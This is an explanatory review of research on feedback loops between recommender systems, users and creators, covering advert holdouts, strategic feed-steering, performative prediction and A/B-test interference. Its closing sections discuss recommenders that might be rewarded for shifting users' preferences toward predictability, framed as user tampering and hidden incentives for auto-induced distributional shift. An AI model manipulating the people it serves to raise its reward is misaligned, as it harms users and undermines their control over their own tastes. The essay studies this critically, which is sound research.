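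The median person without adverts wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with $31.04 for the median person with adverts. The difference was not statistically significant, though the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, or about 10%. People with adverts did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook, possibly because adverts took them to other sites. A company judging by time spent would therefore conclude that adverts make its product noticeably worse, even though the amounts people wanted for giving it up show no clear loss.

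The survey reached only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it missed anyone who had already left because of the adverts. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The holdout also can't separate immediate effects from learned ones, because its members have never had the normal version. To do that, Facebook would have to start showing adverts to some of the holdout's members, or hide adverts from some people who are used to seeing them.

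In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, the outside economists Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most adverts for some of them. Over the next six weeks, those users saw 82% fewer adverts but spent only 6% more active time on Facebook. The researchers kept the extension running for about thirteen more weeks, and the response did not grow. How much people valued Facebook, measured after the first six weeks, did not change either.

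For another group, the extension kept the number of adverts the same but replaced each one with an advert Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Clicks on adverts fell sharply, and in the long run active time fell by 13%. Making the adverts less relevant therefore changed people's time on the site more than removing most of them did. This fits Google's finding that people adapt to the quality of what they have seen.

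### Why the advert experiments disagree

Expressed as elasticities, the final responses are fairly similar. Pandora's was about 0.07, ignoring the sign. In the browser experiment, people spent 6% more time when they saw 82% fewer adverts, which gives almost the same elasticity, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the Facebook holdout at 0.094. The experiments differ mainly in how long people took to respond. Pandora listeners took more than a year, while Facebook users whose adverts were removed had finished responding within six weeks, as far as the data show.

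The LinkedIn and Pandora results differ partly because of definitions. Yan and colleagues use "long-term impact" for the extra effect on top of the short-term one, while Pandora's threefold figure is the ratio of the total effect to the early one. Under LinkedIn's definition, Pandora's long-term impact would be at least twice its short-term impact. Later learning also looks larger at Pandora because the immediate effect is so small. An extra audio advert barely changes how long anyone listens that day, whereas adding adverts to a feed raises revenue at once because there are more adverts to click.

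The size and visibility of the change probably matter too. The browser extension removed most adverts at once, which people could easily notice, whereas Pandora's heaviest group went from about 3.6 adverts an hour to 5.0. People can also scroll past an advert in a feed but have to sit through one on the radio. Facebook users who tire of adverts can learn to ignore them, which would reduce advert clicks, the outcome Google measured, without much change in time spent.

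The browser experiment may also have been too small to detect slow growth. If its participants were split evenly among its four groups, a comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations before adjusting for earlier behaviour. The measured effect on an overall index of engagement was 0.03 after six weeks and 0.02 after nineteen. Adjusting for six weeks of earlier data makes the estimates more precise, but a rise from 0.03 to 0.05 could still go unnoticed. The experiment is good evidence against a large delayed response to fewer adverts on desktop Facebook, but it does not rule out a modest one. Nineteen weeks is also well short of the year that Pandora's listeners needed.

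### Users who steer their feeds

In all these experiments, people adapt to a system without necessarily trying to influence it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, study people who do try. They model a user and a platform as players in a repeated game. The platform moves first by committing to a rule that turns its estimate of the user into recommendations. The user, who knows the rule, decides how to behave. At each step the platform recommends an item Z, the user responds with some behaviour B, such as a click or a skip, and both receive a payoff. The platform then updates its estimate using Bayes' rule:

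μ_new(i) = μ_old(i) × q_i(B | Z) / Σⱼ μ_old(j) × q_j(B | Z)

Here μ(i) is the probability the platform assigns to the user being of kind i, and q_i(B | Z) is the probability that a user of that kind responds to Z with B. A naive user chooses the best response to each item as if it were the only item. A strategic user also considers how that response will change later recommendations.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, a follow-up experiment, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) describe a viewer who likes cat videos but likes many other kinds more. Suppose the platform considers this viewer equally likely to be a cat fan, who would click on a cat video 90% of the time, or a general viewer, who would click 30% of the time. If the estimated probability that the viewer is a cat fan rises above 60%, the next ten videos will all be of cats. Otherwise they will be a mixture. The viewer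 gets 1 unit of enjoyment from the cat video on offer, 0.2 from each of the next ten videos if they are all of cats, and 0.6 from each if they are mixed.

| Response | Enjoyment now | New probability of "cat fan" | Enjoyment from next ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 75% | 2 | 3 |
| Skip | 0 | 12.5% | 6 | 6 |

A naive viewer clicks on the video because watching it is worth 1 and skipping it is worth 0. A strategic viewer skips it and ends up with twice the enjoyment. Skipping is the better choice if the viewer expects to watch at least three more videos, since each one is worth 0.4 more in a mixed feed.

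The best tactic depends on what the viewer thinks the platform records. Someone who believes that only likes count can watch the cat video and not like it, while someone who believes that viewing time counts has to scroll away. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry assume that users know the platform's rule perfectly, but expect the problems to be worse when users guess wrong. Users rarely know the rule that well, although X's published weights bring its users closer than most.

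### A test with random songs

Cen and colleagues tested the idea with a custom-built music player. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. Only the instructions varied. The player always chose songs at random, so nothing a participant did could affect the next song.

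Before the first session, the researchers told half of the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the others that the study was about what people like in general. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to the time spent on each song, and told a third nothing about how it worked. A naive user would behave the same way whatever the researchers said.

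People expecting personal recommendations pressed like or dislike on 3.6 more songs, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have accepted a worse listening session to give the algorithm more information. People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked listening time. People who had heard nothing about what it tracked fell in between, which suggests that they already assumed ratings count.

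One result does not fit the model well. A strategic user who expects no recommendations has no reason to care what the algorithm tracks, so the information should have mattered much more to people who were expecting some, but Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction. They suggest that people brought habits from Spotify and similar services into the study. Some participants may instead have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, though that would not easily explain why people told about listening time used the like button less, since their instructions never mentioned the button. The promise of recommendations may also have made people more interested in the task. The experiment gives good evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour, and somewhat weaker evidence that people plan ahead as the model describes.

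In a survey afterwards, many participants said they try to influence what the services they use every day recommend. One disliked a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up anyway, to hear more punk. Others avoid liking songs they enjoy so that similar ones don't fill their feed, open links in private browsing, or keep several YouTube accounts. Cen and colleagues put the share who try to influence recommendations at about 47%, but they used ChatGPT to classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The true figure for these participants could be much higher or lower, and they were not a representative sample of the public.

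People who used Spotify or similar services more than once a week rated 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, while less frequent users rated 1.5 more. This difference is consistent with people steering more when they have more to gain. Because the songs were random, the experiment could not show whether steering gets people better recommendations.

### How far ahead a user has to look

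Steering is harder for people who are drawn to things they don't value much. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. In this model, the user decides deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they continue. The algorithm maximises listening time, so it favours the singer's songs.

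Shirali reverses the order of moves, so that users first settle on a pattern of behaviour and the algorithm, which has plenty of data, then adapts to it. If enough people want calm music, the algorithm will recommend it from the start. Users whose preference is too rare to change the default have more difficulty, because they must first reject the recommended singer to show what they want.

Let r(a) be the value to the user of a session with the singer and r(b) the higher value of a session with calm music. The user counts each later session at γ times the one before, where γ is below 1. Always accepting the singer is worth r(a) / (1 − γ). Refusing once gives nothing now and calm music from then on, which is worth γ × r(b) / (1 − γ). Refusing is better when γ exceeds r(a) / r(b). Shirali restates this in terms of the user's effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly how many interactions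 ahead the user takes into account:

1 / (1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 to the user and the singer 9, the user has to look more than ten interactions ahead to have a reason to refuse the singer. If the singer is worth only 5, looking two ahead is enough. Users who don't look that far ahead keep accepting the singer, so the algorithm keeps recommending the singer. Users have to look furthest ahead when the two options are close in value, but that is also when they lose least per session by accepting the singer.

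A button to express disinterest can shorten the required horizon, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. It lets the user sometimes listen to the singer and still show that they would rather have something else, when otherwise they could object only by giving up the music altogether. If the singer keeps people listening twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button reduces the user's payoff by 1 unit, the required horizon in the first example falls from 10 interactions to 6.5 under Shirali's formula. The "not interested" buttons on many platforms could work this way, as long as the ranking gives them enough weight.

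Shirali's results come from an idealised game in which users know how much they value each option and the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real users have to work out their own preferences and how the system responds at the same time, so the burden on them may well be heavier.

### Why strategic clicks mislead

A recommender that treats clicks as evidence of taste will wrongly record that the viewer in the earlier example dislikes cat videos. As long as the rule for building the feed stays the same, this mistake does little harm and may even help. The viewer gets the mixed feed they want and is probably more likely to keep watching. Cen and colleagues show more generally that steering by users can raise a platform's payoff under a fixed algorithm, because users make up for the algorithm's faults when their interests are close enough to the platform's.

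The company's predictions can fail when it considers a new rule, such as showing at most one cat video a day whatever people click on. Under that rule this viewer would click on the cat video, because one click could no longer fill the feed with cats, but the company would expect a skip based on past behaviour. It would therefore underestimate how well the new rule would work, and collecting more data under the old rule would only make it more confident in the wrong forecast. Cen and colleagues prove that such forecasts can be arbitrarily bad when users are strategic. They also prove that giving the platform a wider range of user models to choose from, which normally improves predictions, can lower its payoff.

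No simple correction would work for everyone, because the viewer avoided something they liked and the punk fan praised a song they disliked. A company would have to know why each person clicked as they did before it could tell which way to adjust the data.

A live A/B test avoids forecasting from old data, but the company can still misread the result. If a new version gets more likes, users may be enjoying it more, or they may be pressing the button more often to correct poor recommendations. In the music experiment, a change of wording alone produced an 80% difference in ratings between groups whose songs came from the same random pool. Users' knowledge of the system is part of the user state, so Google's daily comparison would detect that people on B had come to behave differently, but not whether their tastes or their tactics had changed.

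Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest designing algorithms that give people no reason to steer their recommendations, for example by offering a choice of several algorithms or better ways to give feedback. A viewer could then watch a cat video without worrying that it will lead to recommendations for many more.

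## What happens when users and algorithm adapt to each other

When a viewer skips a cat video, the next version of the model recommends fewer of them, so the viewer has fewer chances to watch one and the platform collects less evidence about whether they like cats. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour, behaviour becomes training data, and the retrained system recommends something different. The advert experiments measured how people adapt to a setting that engineers held fixed for months. In ordinary use, the system also keeps changing in response to the people adapting to it.

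### A taste that follows the feed

Suppose a feed contains only football and cooking videos. Let p be the strength of a person's taste for football, with 1 − p left for cooking, and let the share of football in the feed be

q(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

A person with p = 0.6 gets a feed that is about 69% football. Ranking tends to exaggerate in this way because it puts the highest-scoring items first. A system that always picked the single best item would show this person nothing but football, so the formula is a mild case. After each round of viewing, the person's taste moves a tenth of the way towards the feed, and the retrained system learns the new taste exactly:

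p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1 × [q(p(t)) − p(t)]

| Round | Taste for football | Football in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 69.2% |
| 1 | 0.609 | 70.9% |
| 2 | 0.619 | 72.6% |
| 3 | 0.630 | 74.3% |
| 5 | 0.653 | 78.0% |
| 10 | 0.722 | 87.1% |
| 20 | 0.862 | 97.5% |
| 30 | 0.945 | 99.7% |

A mild preference has become almost exclusive, although the system's estimate of the person's taste was exactly right at every step. Someone who starts at 0.4 drifts towards cooking in the same way. Someone at exactly 0.5 stays there, but even a tiny change starts a drift one way or the other.

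The drift depends on the assumption that the feed exaggerates. The gap between feed and taste is

q(p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is positive whenever p is between 0.5 and 1. If the feed shows football exactly in proportion to taste, q(p) equals p and the gap is zero. Taste then stays at 0.6 however impressionable the person is and however often the system retrains. The figure of a tenth affects only the speed.

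Calibration re-ranks a feed to match a user's past behaviour. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) simulated repeated retraining with a form of calibration that matches the popularity of recommended items to the popularity of the user's earlier choices. With a suitable strength setting, it had a lasting effect on the bias towards popular items. The simulated users picked at random from a list of 30 recommendations and had no tastes that could change, so the result covers changes in the data but not changes in people's tastes.

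The football model also assumes that people's preferences shift towards what they see and that nothing, such as boredom, counteracts this shift. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people quickly tire of very similar content. This creates a negative feedback loop in which the more football the feed shows, the less the person wants.

People may also have underlying tastes that they tend to return to. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a pull back towards such tastes in its model and works out when tastes settle. If the football model includes a pull of one tenth per round back towards 0.6, the feed still changes the person's taste, but the drift stops at 0.75, with a feed that is 90% football.

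Ignoring changes in taste can also make a safeguard useless. In the model that Chee and colleagues use, the platform never recommends harmful material, but a user who rejects its suggestions may find some elsewhere. The platform maximises

C − λ(1 − C)h

where C is the chance that the user clicks on a recommendation, h is the chance that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful, and λ is the weight on avoiding harm. If tastes are fixed, h is a constant, so anything that raises C also reduces harm. The platform picks the same items whether λ is zero or enormous. If recommendations change tastes, they also change h, and the most clickable items may be the ones that make harmful material more appealing.

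*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) attributes the reinforcement to changes in the user's interests rather than to the feed. In its basic example, interest in an item rises a little after a click, which makes the next click more likely, and falls a little when the user sees the item and ignores it. Even a feed chosen at random eventually drives interests to extremes, though slowly. A system that predicts interests perfectly and shows the top items does so much faster. Random exploration usually slows the process, but it can speed it up by uncovering the items with the strongest reinforcement. The only sure way to prevent extremes is to limit how often each item appears, which requires a steady supply of new items.

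A proportional feed is therefore safe only if people's own clicks do not reinforce their tastes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) runs into a similar difficulty. It simulates two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records and retraining the recommender every month. In each run, simulated users took a fixed share of their choices from the recommender's top 20 and made the rest unaided. Their consumption became more concentrated on a few items whatever that share was, including zero. Recommendations cannot explain the narrowing at zero, so the likely cause is the formula for unaided choice, which draws 40% of its options from the person's own most frequent past choices and another 40% from whatever is popular at the time.

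Recommendations did affect which products people had in common. The Gini coefficient of purchases is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a single product accounts for all sales. For total Amazon purchases, it was 0.71 without recommendations and 0.95 when people always followed one algorithm's recommendations.

All of these results depend on assumptions about people that would have to be checked on a real platform. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reviews the evidence on whether what people engage with affects what they see, whether what they see affects what they think, and whether what they think affects what they engage with. It concludes that each effect probably exists in some form, but may be small and depend on context. The studies also measured things too differently for anyone to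 combine them into evidence of a complete loop.

### Training on data the model has caused

When a model's predictions go out of date, a company will usually retrain it on new data. If the model itself changed the outcomes it was predicting, the new data will reflect its influence, and the retrained model will change the outcomes again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens as this process repeats. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome, as when a bank charges a risky borrower a high interest rate and so makes default more likely.

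Let D(θ) be the data that appear when the company uses a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of model:

Stable: θ_S = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

Optimal: θ_O = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data its own use would produce.

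A small example, adapted from a coin-tossing problem in the paper, shows the difference. A music service has two kinds of listener. Without the influence of its predictions, 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second would play a jazz track. For every percentage point the service's prediction is above or below 50%, the true rate rises or falls by 0.2 points, perhaps because the service gives tracks with higher predictions a better place on the screen.

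The first model predicts a 60% chance that the first kind of listener will play the track, and 62% of them do. The retrained model predicts 62%, and 62.4% play it. With further retraining, the model settles at 62.5%, where prediction and behaviour agree. This stable model has an average squared error of 0.2344 over all listeners. The optimal model predicts 66.7% for the first kind, which is more than three points too high because only 63.3% then play the track. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.2333, because its predictions push the two kinds of listener further from 50%, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

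When users adapt to the algorithm, ordinary retraining does not find the optimal model, because it treats each batch of data as given and ignores the model's influence on it. Whether other training methods would reward a system for changing the distribution of its own data (auto-induced distributional shift) is a separate question.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

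ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the jazz example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round, so a few rounds bring the model close to the stable one.

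If users react more sharply, retraining may never settle. Suppose that when the service predicts that at least half its listeners want a track, it plays the track so often that nobody wants it, and when it predicts less than half, it plays the track so rarely that everybody wants it. The model's predictions will alternate between 0% and 100% for as long as the company keeps retraining it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. The large neural networks in modern recommenders generally don't meet the curvature condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will converge.

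The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the company uses it, which is not true when people's tastes change. The football rule produces one set of data from a person at 0.6 and another from the same person thirty rounds later. Convergence also does not mean that the outcome is good for anyone. The football feed also approaches a stable point, where the person wants and gets only football and the system has nothing new to learn.

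### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant to the reminder videos' ranking scores for these users until each had received one. The campaign therefore added at most one video to a feed of about 400 a day.

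Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users, half from each group, through the campaign week and for eight weeks afterwards. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%.

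The effect outlasted the campaign. Late-night use was 13.8% higher in the campaign week, 6.9% higher in the following week and 3.6% higher in the eighth week after that. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Luo and colleagues explain the result as forced exploration. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities rarely shows them any, so it rarely gets evidence that could correct the mistake. Changing the recommendation policy also carries a penalty, so a little evidence isn't enough to change it. Suppose a user's true interest is 0.5, the system's estimate is 0.2, and the feed changes only if the estimate moves by more than 0.1. In an ordinary week, the new data might get 10% of the weight, which moves the estimate to 0.23 and leaves the feed as it was. If the campaign produces more informative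 data with a weight of 50%, the estimate moves to 0.35, and the feed changes and stays changed after the campaign ends. X deliberately collects data in a similar way when it moves a little-seen post up the feed.

On this account, the users' tastes need not have changed. The system learned something that was already true of them and became harder to stop using.

Several checks support the explanation. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, the treatment group used it no more than the control group. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, did not change either. The mix of videos in the feed did change. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of celebrity entertainment was 0.6% higher. Across 38 categories, those that had most often appeared alongside celebrity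 content before the campaign gained the most.

This pattern is also some evidence against the main rival explanation, that the reminders worked as adverts for celebrity content. Adverts should make people more likely to watch celebrity videos and similar material when the feed offers them. People became more likely to watch what the feed offered in most categories, but the increase was not significantly larger in categories close to celebrity entertainment. Luo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They also argue that the effects of simple persuasion or novelty would have faded sooner and would not have rearranged the whole feed.

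Their remaining evidence is weaker. They expected the largest shift towards celebrity content among users who had previously received a moderate amount of it. The estimates follow that pattern, but none of the differences between groups of users is statistically significant. The rise in late-night use was also largest in the campaign week. One video of less than thirty seconds can hardly improve a whole week's feed directly, so either the system learned from it within days or something else kept people awake. Staying up late may become a habit. Longer nights could also change the mix of videos even if the system learned nothing new about users' interest in celebrities, if people watch more gaming videos at 3 a.m. than at noon.

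Random assignment gives strong evidence that the campaign increased use, and the lasting change in the feed makes algorithmic learning a plausible reason. The experiment did not measure sleep. The message may have worked on some people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Late-night use in this group was about 2% lower among those in the treatment group, though the difference was only marginally significant.

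### Creators learn what the algorithm rewards

The videos available to a recommender also change, because creators respond to how it ranks their work. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) presents a model in which users who keep watching the same creator move towards that creator's opinions, while the creator moves towards the audience, until both settle. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2026) that some standard learning algorithms give creators less and less reason to make an effort.

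In this model, several creators compete for one recommendation at each step. The platform chooses based on their past work, because it cannot judge new work until users have responded to it. Being recommended adds 1 to a creator's payoff, while effort reduces the payoff whether or not the creator is recommended. Good work today can benefit a creator only through later recommendations, which creators value less the further away they are.

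Suppose effort of size e lowers a creator's payoff by e², and creators value each step at 0.9 times the one before. The learning rate η determines how strongly one piece of work affects later recommendations. Effort e raises the chance of being chosen at each later step by at most ηe, and the weights on those steps add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the benefit is at most 9ηe. A sensible creator won't put in effort that lowers their payoff by more than this benefit, so e² ≤ 9ηe, which means e ≤ 9η. Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore lowers the limit on effort from 0.9 to 0.09.

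Standard algorithms lower the learning rate over time, because each new observation matters less once the platform has seen many. This makes sense if a creator's quality is fixed. But if creators can choose their quality, established ones can make less effort, and the upper limit on effort falls towards zero. Hu and colleagues show that a platform can keep effort up by punishing creators for poor work, though it must set the criteria carefully because the punishment is delayed.

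The model leaves out some reasons for creators to work hard. In the model, they plan all their work in advance and cannot react to what happens. Real platforms can also assess a new video from its content and its first few viewers, which rewards good work sooner. The result identifies a risk in learning slowly from a creator's record, but does not show that quality is falling on any particular platform.

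Zheng and Zhao (2025), who both work at the games company Roblox, describe a new format for thumbnails in a recommendation feed in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. The format had no significant effect in A/B tests, but the company's analyses after launch found an improvement in two separate phases. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, and that the ranking system then gave more exposure to the content that benefited. They don't report the size of the gain, and other changes could have contributed to it because the comparison after launch had no randomised control group.

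### What an A/B test on users cannot detect

If Zheng and Zhao's explanation is right, the original tests failed because creators had little reason to redesign anything for a small group of users, and a longer test would have had the same problem. A long A/B test can detect a loop that runs entirely through one person's tastes, as in the football example, because each user stays in one group and carries their own history. But a loop that runs through a shared model or a shared supply of videos can cause interference, where the treatment of one group changes the results of the other.

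Suppose a new version of the recommender immediately raises clicks per user from 100 to 105. If everyone had it, creators would adapt and the training data would change, adding another 15 clicks for a total of 120. Suppose also that this extra gain grows in proportion to the share of users on the new version and is the same for users on either version.

| Users on the new version | Clicks, old version | Clicks, new version | Difference in the test |
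|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101.5 | 106.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 107.5 | 112.5 | 5 |

The test shows a gain of 5 at either size, while the true effect of a full launch is 20. Adding users or weeks would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. If the adaptation were harmful, for example because creators learned to write misleading titles, the test would miss the harm too.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how the treatment group in an experiment can affect the control group through shared training data. When a new algorithm promotes recent posts, the treatment group clicks on more of them. The old algorithm trains on the same pool of clicks, so it begins to show more recent posts to the control group. The paper calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. A similar spillover may have affected the sleep-reminder experiment, because both groups used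 the same recommender. Luo and colleagues argue that any spillover would have made the control group more like the treatment group, so the true effect would be larger than their estimate.

Engineers can train each version on data from its own group only. Zheng and Zhao recommend this in principle, with equal numbers of users in each group, but warn that it can be prohibitively expensive. It also doesn't address adaptation by creators, who make the same video for both groups. A cheaper method is to increase the share of users on the new version in stages and check whether the measured effect grows. This can reveal adaptation if it favours one group. In the table's example, the measured effect would not grow, because both groups improve and the gap between them stays at 5.

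Assigning creators instead of users to the two versions creates a different problem. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains that creators who get higher scores crowd out the others. If half the creators rise from 100 views to 110 only by taking views from the other half, who fall to 90, the test shows a gain of 20 views, even though everyone would return to 100 after a full launch.

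Some companies therefore randomise groups instead of individual viewers. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) assigns users and creators to groups together, so engineers can compare viewing time and the number of active creators. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) randomises clusters of connected users. The system it tested gave posts extra weight when a viewer's feedback was likely to encourage the creator to keep posting. An early version raised the number of retained creators by 5.26%. Randomising individual viewers could easily have missed this gain, because most creators would have had some of their audience in both the treatment and control groups.

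## Whether training rewards a system for changing its users

The football feed turned a mild preference into an almost exclusive one, although nothing in its training rewarded that change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that real systems are rewarded for such changes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that the way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because the system can then show people items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

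Zach Freitas-Groff, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, agreed that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubted that any already did. Russell's claim needs four things to be true:

- A system can move what people want.
- People whose tastes have moved click more.
- The training method can detect that gain.
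- The gain is large enough to learn, despite noise and despite the immediate clicks that come from serving present tastes.

A system that learns only to predict the next click cannot detect the gain from changing its users, so Russell's argument is weakest for the simple click-maximisers he describes. It is stronger for systems whose training counts what people do later, some of which are now in use.

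### The case for and against each step

Freitas-Groff distinguished changing what people want from telling them about something new. A viewer who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos and so become more predictable, but may have had a taste for such videos all along. Ozzie Gooen, replying in the same thread, thought preferences and information were hard to separate, and asked which of the two a dispute about abortion would involve. He also pointed to people who became more extreme after watching partisan news. Freitas-Groff answered that most of this evidence was anecdotal.

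Field experiments are needed to measure how far recommendations change tastes in practice. But a system rewarded for later clicks gets the same reward whether a viewer found a channel that suited their existing tastes or acquired a new taste. The difference matters when people decide whether the change was harmful.

A recommender system gets more clicks from a user whose tastes it can satisfy more often. Predictability alone is not enough, since someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Suppose one viewer clicks on 30% of football videos and 30% of cooking videos, while another clicks on 60% of football videos and no cooking videos. Their average interest is the same, but a feed gets a 30% click rate from the first viewer whichever it shows, and 60% from the second if it shows only football. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced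 Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that some tastes may be easier to satisfy because there may be more content for them, and because strong tastes may lead to more engagement than neutral ones.

Whether training can detect the gain depends on the horizon. A model like X's learns to predict what a user will do with one post. If that post makes the user click more next month, the extra clicks count as examples for next month's posts, and the post that caused them gets no credit. Reinforcement learning can give it credit, because it trains a system to choose actions that maximise a sum of rewards over time:

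R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the system is called myopic.

Freitas-Groff's main objection is that behaviour is hard to modify, so he expected any gain from changing people to be small compared with noise and the benefit of serving their present tastes. In an invented example of what a system would have to learn, a provocative post is 5 percentage points less likely to be clicked than the best alternative, but it raises the chance of a click on each of the next 100 recommendations by 0.1 percentage points. On average, showing the post loses 0.05 clicks now and gains 0.1 later.

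A myopic system would count only the loss. With γ at 0.9, the later gain is worth 0.009 clicks, so showing the post is still a net loss. It becomes a net gain only when γ is above about 0.985. Noise also makes the gain hard to detect. If people click on about 10% of recommendations, the number of clicks in 100 recommendations has a standard deviation of 3. A simple comparison would need about 56,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the net gain of 0.05 clicks.

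Large platforms have far more users than that, so noise does not rule out the effect. But a system has to learn such effects for many kinds of post and user at once, which leaves less data for each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025), a paper on Pinterest adverts, says immediate rewards vary so much that it is "prohibitively difficult" to estimate a value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each situation.

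Freitas-Groff added that if changing someone takes hundreds of videos, the clicks on those videos should influence the system far more than any change in the person afterwards. Gooen replied that people do spend a lot of time on YouTube and that he had often received recommendations from the same few clusters of videos. This makes long exposure plausible but doesn't answer Freitas-Groff's point. If the videos that change people are also the ones they click on most, a system will show those videos even if it gets no reward for the change.

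### Causing a change and being selected for it

A commenter in the thread, reallyeli, preferred the simpler explanation that people click on extreme political content, so a click-maximising system shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a result. Another commenter, SamClarke, thought it didn't matter whether the algorithm did this "intentionally", since training selects whichever model does best. In reply, reallyeli asked why that model does best, and guessed that training would still select a model that recommends as much extreme content even if such content did not make people more predictable.

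Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, turn much the same question into a definition. Let π be the policy that training produced, and π′ the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if there is some situation s in which

π(s) ≠ π′(s)

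Suppose a system learned the football feed's rule, q(p), by maximising immediate clicks. If it would have learned the same rule even if users' tastes had been fixed, the rule does not count as tampering, even though it pushes people to extremes.

The definition may be too broad. In the jazz example, ordinary retraining settled on a prediction of 62.5%, instead of the 60% it would have reached if predictions had no influence. If that influence worked through listeners' tastes, the difference could change which track the service recommends in some situation. The definition would count this as tampering, even though retraining never rewarded the model for its influence. A difference between the two policies is therefore a sign that influence on users shaped the training, but it does not prove that training selected the policy because of that influence.

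Training a recommender system over a shorter horizon removes a reward for changing its users, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from serving their present tastes.

### An incentive that ordinary training ignores

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is *revealed* if the training method would lead the system to learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough data and a large enough model, and *hidden* if it would not. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In Russell's argument, the incentive is present if users' tastes can change and the changed tastes bring more clicks. It is revealed if the training method can detect that gain, and the system is likely to pursue it if the gain is large enough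 to learn in practice.

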